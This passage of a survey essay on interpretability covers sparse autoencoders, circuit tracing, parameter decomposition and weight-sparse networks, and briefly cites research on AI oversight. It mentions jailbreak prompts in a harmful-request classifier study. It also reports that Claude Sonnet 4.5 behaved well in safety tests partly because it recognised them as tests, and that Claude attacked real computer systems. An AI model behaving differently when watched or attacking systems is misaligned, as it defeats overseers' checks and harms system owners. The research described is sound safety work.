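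Averaging the scores over a dictionary can also mislead. Smith and colleagues imagine a dictionary in which most features each respond to a single pair of words, while a small group of unreadable features reconstructs the activations. In a dictionary of 100,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, 2,304 unreadable features would be enough to reconstruct everything, and the other 97.7 per cent could have perfect labels. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend weighting each score by how often the feature is active. Real dictionaries have a milder version of this problem. Some features are active on more than a tenth of tokens, and people often can't interpret them. Adding a penalty for frequent features largely removed them but made reconstruction slightly worse.

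*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) instead generates labels from a feature's direction in the dictionary. But even a perfect score on the standard test shows only that a label predicts when a feature is active, not what the network uses the feature for or whether the dictionary has left anything out.

### How much the features cover

In 2024, Anthropic trained three dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and these explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active, which leaves about 12 million in use.

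The model could name every London borough, but Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. They thought rare concepts need very large dictionaries, and expected to need about a billion working features to get one for something that occurs once in a billion tokens. Amodei likewise thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, and that researchers have therefore found only a small fraction. But the missing boroughs might not have directions of their own for researchers to find with a larger dictionary. The model could instead identify a borough by combining features for London, local government and parts of the name.

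In 2024, OpenAI measured the coverage of its 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 by replacing one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and testing how well GPT-4 predicted text. It did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the information missing from the reconstructions matters a great deal to GPT-4's performance.

In recent measurements, public dictionaries capture activations much better in some layers than in others. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used Google's Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. On the study's prompts, the dictionaries left 6 per cent of the variance in the activations unexplained in the first layer and up to 53 per cent in a late one. Larger dictionaries would probably do better, but researchers often use ones of this size.

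The percentage of variance explained can be misleading. In some models a few activations are far larger than the rest, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that up to 99.9 per cent of the variance can then lie along a single direction. A dictionary that reproduces this direction scores close to 100 per cent whatever else it misses. One dictionary explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

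No dictionary so far can show that a model lacks some piece of knowledge, because the knowledge could be in the part of the model that the dictionary doesn't cover. Being able to show such gaps was one of the attractions of reading a model instead of questioning it. Olah has warned that much of a network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*).

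### Whether the features are the model's own

A dictionary could account for everything in the activations and still be only one of many ways to divide them up. Researchers have tested this by changing things that shouldn't matter, such as the dictionary's size or the random values that training starts from.

Features often split as the dictionary grows. In Anthropic's first large study of dictionaries (2023), a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. A larger one had three, including one mainly for digits and one mainly for letters. This might simply be greater detail. *Absorption* is a more serious problem. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on some words that do, such as "short", because a separate feature for "short" also represented its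 first letter. The sparsity term encourages this because it penalises one active feature less than two. Someone who trusted the label "starts with S" would draw wrong conclusions about those words.

Even dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can learn different features. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, only about 30 per cent of the features recurred. Delisle and Tan found that the most important features can be the least stable. In models with massive activations, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. They attribute this to the one dominant direction in the activations, which has no unique breakdown into sparse features, so each run represents it with a different set.

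They therefore removed that direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent, depending on the model, so much of the instability in those models came from a correctable fault in the method.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues are more optimistic about dictionaries in general. They suppose that a model contains a fixed set of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, larger dictionaries should keep many of the features found in smaller ones, and a large enough dictionary should contain both a broad feature and the narrower ones it covers. Both predictions held for dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. The tests used two embedding models, which turn a text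 into a list of numbers for search and comparison, so the results may not carry over to models that generate text.

Recurrence still wouldn't prove that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the features got automated label scores similar to those from trained models. This can happen because a random network still receives real text, and different words produce different activations, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. A good label score alone therefore can't show whether a feature reflects knowledge in the weights or only information in the input, and someone reading a model for its knowledge needs a random network as a comparison.

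### Letting description length choose the dictionary

If splitting can go on indefinitely, researchers need some reason to stop. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose to choose the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activations. To describe one set of activations, someone lists the active features and their strengths. With $k$ active features, a dictionary of $D$ and $v$ bits for each strength, the list takes roughly

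$$k\,(\log_2 D+v)\ \text{bits}$$

plus corrections for whatever the reconstruction gets wrong. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active feature. With a hundred active features, 16,384 in the dictionary and 8 bits for each strength, the list takes 2,200 bits. A dictionary twice as large pays for itself only if it gets by with 95 active features or fewer, assuming equally good reconstructions.

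Ayonrinde and colleagues tested dictionaries of different sizes on images of handwritten digits. Very large dictionaries memorised whole digits, and very small ones built the digits from tiny fragments. Dictionaries of intermediate size gave the shortest descriptions, and their features were pen strokes. The researchers also argue that people must be able to understand each feature separately, since a short description is of little use if each feature changes the meaning of the rest.

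The same calculation gives a rough idea of whether a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B compresses anything. If the reconstruction error behaves like noise spread evenly over the 2,304 activations, leaving 6 per cent of the variance unexplained, as in the first layer, saves about 4,700 bits per token. Leaving 53 per cent unexplained, as in the late layer, saves only about 1,050. Listing a hundred features takes 2,200 bits, so using the dictionary would shorten the description in the first layer but lengthen it in the late one. The assumption of evenly spread noise is crude, as the massive activations show, and the calculation ignores the size of the dictionary itself. But a list of features with sensible labels isn't necessarily a shorter description than the activations.

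### DeepMind's comparison with a simpler method

There is no list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against. Smith and colleagues therefore tested whether dictionaries help with a practical task, recognising when a user's request to a chat model is harmful. Their results, published in March 2025, were mostly negative.

The alternative method was a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a layer's activations with the weights fitted to labelled examples. The team expected a probe to pick up accidental patterns in its training data because it can use all the activations. They expected a handful of clean features from a dictionary to be less prone to this and to work better on new kinds of request.

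The study used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 4,046 training prompts. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to trick a model into complying. Others made an innocent request about a harmful text, for example by asking only how many words it contained. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent requests of kinds that hadn't appeared in training.

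The measure was AUROC, the probability that the method gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on unseen prompts of the same kind and 0.999 on the hardest test. No single feature from the dictionary could fit the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features fitted them and handled unseen prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

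The dictionaries had been trained on general text, so the team trained them further on chats. That closed only about half the gap. Another test showed the dictionary was losing relevant information. A probe fitted to the reconstructions scored 0.048 lower on the hardest test than one fitted to the original activations, or 0.039 lower after the extra training. On familiar prompts, the difference was under 0.003, so testing only on those can make a reconstruction seem good enough when it would do worse on other inputs.

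Smith and colleagues could not settle on one cause. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the necessary directions. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case restricting a method to a few features would not make it more likely to select the right ones.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on many more datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* and found similar results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results for SAEs", but those results disappeared each time they found a stronger method for comparison. Dictionaries helped mainly when the training labels contained many errors, and possibly when there were few examples.

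Another of DeepMind's findings may matter more to someone who wants to learn from a model. Among the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, the team noticed one that responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a classifier could have succeeded by detecting punctuation. The team corrected the data before fitting the probes, so the probes owed part of their success to the dictionary. Unlike a linear probe, for which someone must choose the concept in advance, a dictionary can reveal a concept that nobody asked about. However, Kantamneni and colleagues could find such flaws without a dictionary, by looking at the texts that most activate a linear probe.

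### Practical aims and full understanding

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling dictionaries to larger models one of its two main goals. After these results, it gave SAE research a lower priority but kept dictionaries as one tool among several. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues on the team explained a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering and would work on specific safety problems, trying the simplest methods first.

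They regretted spending much of 2024 on reducing reconstruction error. Eliminating it would have been wonderful, but nobody could say what merely reducing it would make possible. They now wanted each project to have a *proxy task*, a measurable test that stands in for the real goal. Their main example came from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped misbehaving in safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Directions from SAEs worked no better here than ones found by simpler methods.

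The team still considers dictionaries powerful for discovery. Researchers have used them to find that models represent whether they know anything about a person or place, and to help audit models with planted goals. Such discovery is closer to what microscope AI needs than classifying harmful requests is, but it falls far short of reading out everything a model has learned.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on the GPT-4 dictionary, defended the larger goal of fully understanding networks. He thinks this would help researchers the way a debugger helps programmers. Messages printed by a program each give a small and possibly misleading clue to a fault, while a debugger shows what the program is doing and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also thinks a full understanding would be more likely to carry over to future models that differ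 from today's.

Gao also disputes that ambitious work lacks good tests. One such test is to replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written labels and see whether the model still performs well. This is far harder to pass than the usual test of labels, because small errors in many labels could ruin the output. By his own account, every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise. He sees that as room for measurable progress. He would begin with small models that people can understand completely, such as an interpretable version of GPT-1, and apply the lessons to larger ones.

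A sceptical commenter on his essay argues that even answering one question at a time doesn't fully avoid dealing with the detail of a large model, because a perfect answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes it. The objection applies to the dictionaries because the variance they leave unexplained could include something that changes the answer.

#### Reading the neurons after all

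*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Nick Cammarata in October 2026, argued that researchers had turned to dictionaries for the wrong reason. Cammarata, who gave microscope AI its name and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped persuade the field that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He now thinks this was largely a misreading. He says the neuron for cat faces and car fronts responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, including fox faces and flames. He blames the confusing last layer of InceptionV1 on its design and on weak tools. With later improvements in design, and no change in size or training data, he finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

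His evidence for language models is preliminary. He estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job. A pole is one of the two directions, positive or negative, in which a neuron can be active. In GPT-2 XL, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he judged that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of that model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, cautions that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and the standards for success differ.

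Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed with a technical study from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They say neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly, and they test the descriptions in several ways, including by simulating how the neurons respond. One clear advantage neurons have over dictionary features is that they are parts of the model itself and don't change when someone retrains an SAE.

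IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata's idea of a single meaning is too broad, and that several of the examples still look mixed. The label "pointed things", for example, could cover both a cat and a car. He also doubts that labels for individual neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with others.

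A full set of labels would be short enough for one person to read. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so ten words for each neuron's two poles would total about 33 million words, which a fast reader could finish in three months of nonstop reading. But the labels would be more like a parts list than an explanation, because the model's knowledge also depends on how the neurons connect.

#### Amodei's target

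In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the tool he had in mind to an MRI scanner and bet strongly that a sophisticated, reliable version would exist within five to ten years.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from the route he had described. The team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but over the previous year it had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now looks for the causes of unwanted behaviour and for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Finding such reasoning has become more urgent because newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve harder problems without writing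 out their reasoning.

The change brings Anthropic's team closer to DeepMind's position, although both still do some basic research. It is compatible with Amodei's target, since detecting most problems doesn't necessarily require a complete account of the model. But some of the team's recent work has been investigating incidents after Claude had already attacked real computer systems, which is far from a scan that reliably finds such problems in advance.

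## Tracing computations and decomposing weights

Suppose a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and a dictionary of features shows that its features for Dallas, Texas and Austin were all active. The model may have placed Dallas in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it may have memorised the whole sentence, with the Texas feature active only because texts about Dallas tend to mention Texas. A list of active features can't show which happened, because it leaves out how one feature affects another.

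Some researchers trace how features influence one another while a model answers one prompt. Others split the weights themselves into parts that each do one job, and still others train networks whose weights are easier to read from the start.

### Tracing one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described a method that produces a diagram of the features that led a model from a prompt to its next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic had released five months earlier.

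A transformer alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each position. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not how the neurons produced them. Ameisen and colleagues therefore use a *cross-layer transcoder*. It learns to predict what each block of neurons puts out from what goes in, again with only a few features active at a time:

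$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ stands for the activations reaching layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ for the strengths of the features that read from that layer, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ for the predicted output of the layer's neurons. Each feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones, so the sum includes features from earlier layers. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token.

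With a trained transcoder, the researchers analyse a prompt like this:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and record how much attention each position pays to the others. From here on they hold this attention fixed.
2. They replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. Wherever the transcoder's prediction is off, they add the missing amount as an "error node", so that the final output matches the original exactly.
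3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the answer.
4. They delete the features and connections that matter least to the answer.
5. They label the remaining features and group those that do the same job.
6. They return to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

The calculation in step 3 is simple because, once the attention is fixed, the path from one feature to another involves only multiplication and addition. A source feature $s$ with strength $a_s$ contributes

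$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to a target feature $t$, and these contributions, together with those from the prompt's tokens and the error nodes, add up to the target's total input. The results form an *attribution graph*, with features as nodes and contributions as connections.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Deleting the least important nodes typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, roughly the share of the input to important nodes that the graph accounts for. For one short prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87, one with 55 scored 0.70, and one with 27 scored 0.58.

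#### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" lead to a group of features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested this by suppressing one group of features at a time. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

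They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, to find the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a memorised sentence about Dallas would not produce the capital of California. The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

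#### How Haiku adds

For 36 + 59, one set of features in Haiku estimates the rough size of the sum. Another computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, and later features combine the two results into 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it output 91, while adding 6 to 6 in the same way would give 92, so the account is incomplete.

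When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the one, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

Circuit tracing also supports a concern raised by the experiments of Merullo and colleagues, that a faithful account of how a language model adds might be much longer than an account of addition. In a smaller, 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 features that are prominent in adding two-digit numbers. Some of these are probably fragments of broader features, but there are still far more of them than the five waves used by the network that does modular addition.

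### How often tracing works, and where it fails

Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are all successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Haiku appears to plan some rhymes before it starts a line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected to show that it writes verse one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. For a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

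#### Error terms

The Haiku transcoder has an average reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. The graph represents this error as nodes that contribute to later features but have no labels or inputs, so the computation can't be traced back past them. In one example, a user asks for malware in garbled spelling and capitals, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what caused the refusal.

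The error nodes make the output match exactly, so the match is not evidence that anyone has understood the computation. Without the error nodes, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts. Those prompts were somewhat harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues had left out tokens that the model predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence.

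#### Attention and silent features

Holding attention fixed hides how the model computed where to attend. For example, if a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this output came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, which is the part that matters for extracting knowledge.

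Graphs also include only active features, although an inactive one can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names switch off, so it answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the invented Michael Batkin. To explain a wrong answer about a half-familiar name, a researcher has to know why these features were inactive, and there are tens of millions of inactive features to search. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing the two prompts, which works only for someone who already suspects the cause.

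#### Whether the model works the same way

The transcoder might produce the right output by a different method from the model's. To test this, researchers ablated features in the original model and checked whether later features changed as the graph predicted. The predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same change in the original model and in its substitute, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially with each further layer.

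The checks on individual graphs are less strict. The researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, try several layers and use the one with the largest effect. For some features, the intervention itself guarantees agreement with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the final answer, such as the switch to Sacramento, because the procedure doesn't guarantee them.

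Making a graph shorter can make it less faithful. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to ...", a separate transcoder for each layer gives a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A cross-layer transcoder collapses the chain into features in the first layer, which is much easier to read. But the longer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents how the model reaches the answer.

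### Why a graph is not a reading of the weights

A graph covers the features, attention and errors of one prompt, and another prompt may activate different features for the same task. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Someone who labelled a feature "say *during*" from one graph would have described only some of the cases.

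The transcoder does contain connections that don't depend on the prompt. If one feature writes in a certain direction and a later feature reads in a similar one, the overlap gives a fixed *virtual weight* between them. Reading general rules from a list of these weights is possible in principle but hard in practice, because millions of features share the same activations. Most pairs therefore overlap a little, and even features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight.

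To filter out these meaningless connections, Ameisen and colleagues multiplied each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how active feature $i$ is when feature $j$ is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over a large body of text. Many more of the strongest connections then made sense. But the averages come from activations, so the method again depends on the choice of text. It also handles suppression badly. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together and the formula gives zero. The unfiltered weights were readable in the narrow domain of two-digit addition, where most connections fitted the features' roles.

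These are also the transcoder's weights, not the model's. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuits would ideally hold for all inputs, but that theirs hold only locally.

#### Hours per prompt

Understanding the circuit for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort, according to Anthropic. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, each satisfying account takes about four times that, or one to two working days. Modern models write thousands of words of reasoning, and Anthropic expects to need better methods and perhaps help from AI to trace them.

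In May 2025, Anthropic released software that generates the graphs for openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Other groups no longer have to write this software themselves, but they still have to interpret the graphs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* tries to automatically group features that respond in the same way to a set of related prompts. On two circuits for recalling capitals, the reduced graphs had an average completeness of 0.83. They averaged 0.53 on a stricter score that counts only complete paths from prompt to answer. Recalling capitals is the method's best-known success, so scores could easily be lower on harder prompts.

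### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* splits a trained network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. It does this using a sample of the data the network handles, and it records which parts each input needs.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, illustrate the idea with a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that hold this fact may be scattered over many neurons and layers, but the researchers argue that these weights form a single pattern. Removing the pattern should change the network's output on inputs that use the fact and on no others.

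The two-neuron layer that kept track of cats, chairs and bread shows what such parts look like. One column of weights for each subject turns the subjects into activations, and the matrix splits into three parts:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\0&0.87&-0.87\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5&0\\0&0.87&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0&-0.5\\0&0&-0.87\end{pmatrix}$$

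For a text that mentions only cats, the first of the three matrices on the right is enough to give the correct activations. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, yield at most as many parts as there are neurons. There are only two neurons here, so these methods can't find the three matrices.

#### Attribution-based decomposition

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a method that looks for parts $P_c$ by reducing three losses together:

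- *Faithfulness.* The parts must add up to the original weights $\theta^*$. The loss is the mean squared difference between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
- *Minimality.* For each input, the method estimates how much each part affects the output, adds up only the most influential parts, and runs the network with those alone. The loss is the difference between this output and the original one.
- *Simplicity.* The parts in use should involve as few independent directions and as few layers as possible. Technically, the loss approximates the sum of the ranks of their matrices.

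All three come from the principle that the best explanation is the shortest. But the method is meant to shorten the description of the parts used on each input, not the full list of parts. A decomposition can therefore meet this goal and still be longer than the weights.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose correct decomposition they knew. One network represented five features with two neurons, and the method found five parts that pointed in almost exactly the right directions (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11 per cent too weak. With 40 features and ten neurons, the parts were about 6 per cent too weak. Another network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found a part for each function, but some parts also computed a little of a second function. This mixing got worse when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers.

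The method was also brittle. The five-feature case worked only after the researchers changed how they estimated influence, and that change didn't help elsewhere. Memory was an even greater obstacle, because each part is as large as the whole network. Splitting a model with 8 billion parameters into a thousand parts would mean storing 8 trillion numbers.

#### Stochastic decomposition

Stochastic parameter decomposition, which followed in June 2025, makes the parts much smaller. Each belongs to a single weight matrix and consists of one column multiplied by one row:

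$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The row $v_c^{\top}$ determines which pattern of activations the part reads, and the column $u_c$ determines what it writes. The parts can outnumber the neurons. Finding a mechanism that spans several layers requires combining these small parts afterwards.

The method also uses a different way to decide which parts an input needs. A small extra network learns to score each part's importance. Important parts stay on, while the strengths of the unimportant ones vary at random between off and fully on, and the output has to stay the same. This is a stricter test than switching all the unimportant parts off together, because if two parts cancel each other, removing both does no harm but removing only one changes the output.

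*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) illustrates a further difficulty with language using the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". If the score depends only on the activations at one position, it can be the same for both occurrences of "bank", although the second is likely to matter more for what follows "manager".

#### The largest language model so far

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This seems to be the largest model that anyone had decomposed as a whole by October 2026. Earlier work had decomposed a toy transformer and a single layer of GPT-2 small.

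The main change was to replace random strengths with adversarial ones. For each input, the method searches for the combination of strengths that most damages the output, and training then adjusts the parts to withstand it. Random trials would seldom find the worst combination. The search can also miss it, so this is a demanding test but not a proof. The method also keeps a remainder for each matrix, which holds whatever the parts leave out, so that the parts and the remainder add up to the original matrix.

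The parts were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features and less prone to splitting. Unlike circuit tracing, the method also decomposes the attention layers. In one layer, two parts together detect the word "it" followed by certain forms of verbs such as "to be". This computation is spread over several attention heads, the units into which designers divide such a layer, so studying one head at a time would show only pieces of it.

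Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they had learned to rewrite by hand the parts of the model involved in predicting emotions. They present this as a proof of concept, but it is good evidence that they understood those parts, because someone who had misunderstood them would probably not have got the intended change. They acknowledge that whether networks outside toy examples have true mechanisms to find is partly a philosophical question.

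#### One matrix of a larger model

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied a related method to larger models (GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B), but to only one weight matrix in each. They require the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix itself and tie each part to a feature in the model's activations, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues judge their parts largely by the model's final output.

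To test the parts, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. For the Gemma matrix, the model succeeded 62 per cent of the time with their method and 20 per cent with that of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues ran both methods themselves, so the comparison may favour theirs.

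Cao and colleagues reached this size partly by dropping the losses that make the parts add up to the weights and survive arbitrary ablations, which had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their parts only have to imitate what the matrix does on the training text. They point out that a transcoder is a special case of their method. The method therefore shares some of circuit tracing's weaknesses, including that it may miss knowledge the model never uses on the training text.

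### Training networks to be readable

Another approach is to train a new network to be simple. Leo Gao, who had argued for starting with small models that people can understand completely, tried this with colleagues at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They force most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then remove as much of the network as they can while it still performs a chosen task well. The remaining part is the circuit for that task.

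Averaged over a set of simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks (networks without this restriction) that predicted their training text about as well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the network wasn't relying on a second copy elsewhere. More accurate circuits needed more connections, just as attribution graphs need to be larger to explain more of a model's behaviour.

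The comparison matches models on predictive ability, so it doesn't show how much sparsity reduces that ability. A dense network can compute any function that a network of the same size can compute with most of its weights at zero, but the reverse isn't true. A sparse network will therefore usually predict worse, or have to be larger to predict as well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes these models as retaining "some language modeling capability". Recall of arbitrary facts is likely to decline most, since the number of facts a network can store grows with the number of its weights.

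The 2026 paper also reports that many individual weights in sparse transformers have their own meaning. Far fewer do in dense models, where one weight can contribute to many unrelated circuits. The paper's proportion is higher when it also counts weights that are zero, but these are trivial to interpret, so the result for nonzero weights is more informative.

#### Models that already exist

Sparse training can't make the weights of an existing model readable, but Gao and his colleagues found a way to connect a sparse network to an existing dense one. They train the sparse network with *bridges*, linear maps that translate the activations of one network into those of the other at each layer. A computation can then start in either network and continue in the other. They train for good predictions from every such mixture.

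A researcher could find a circuit in the sparse network and use the bridges to test whether the same change has the same effect in the dense network. But the sparse network is then another substitute, like a transcoder, and its circuits are hypotheses about the original. If the sparse network lacks the capacity to hold everything the dense one has learned, studying it won't reveal the missing knowledge.

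### Length, labour and scale

The three approaches make different things shorter, and they have reached very different sizes of model:

| | Circuit tracing | Parameter decomposition | Weight-sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people read | A pruned graph for one prompt, often hundreds of nodes | The few parts that an input needs | A circuit for one task, about 16 times smaller than in a dense network |
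| Human labour | A few hours for a short prompt | Automatic labels for parts, then study of each behaviour | Automatic pruning, then study of each circuit |
| Largest model | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67 million parameters whole, or one matrix of an 8-billion-parameter model | Small networks trained for the purpose |

A transcoder contains many more numbers than the model it explains. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one high-end AI chip. It would contain roughly 67 billion numbers, about 25 times as many as the model. The graph for one prompt is short only because it leaves out nearly all of these numbers.

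The same is true of the parts that Cao and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. The matrix they decomposed has 16.8 million weights, while the 36,864 parts contain 302 million numbers, or 18 times as many. On an average token only 32 parts are active, and these contain 1/64 as many numbers as the matrix. Both methods therefore give short explanations of single cases but a very long explanation of the whole.

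Of the three, only sparse training shortens the whole description. A matrix of a million weights at 16 bits each takes 16 million bits. If only one weight in a hundred is nonzero, listing each nonzero weight takes 20 bits for its position and 16 for its value, or 360,000 bits in total. A sparse network loses some of this saving if it has to be larger to perform as well as a dense one.

Labour is hardest to compare, because a "finding" can be anything from the label of one weight to an account of how a model plans a rhyme. Circuit tracing does allow a rough estimate. At three hours a prompt, someone who works 1,800 hours a year could study 600 short prompts and would get a satisfying account of about 150. Anthropic's researchers learned mostly about how Haiku works from their own accounts. They already knew the facts involved, such as the capital of Texas, and this helped them to recognise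 the circuit.

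## Finding individual facts in the weights

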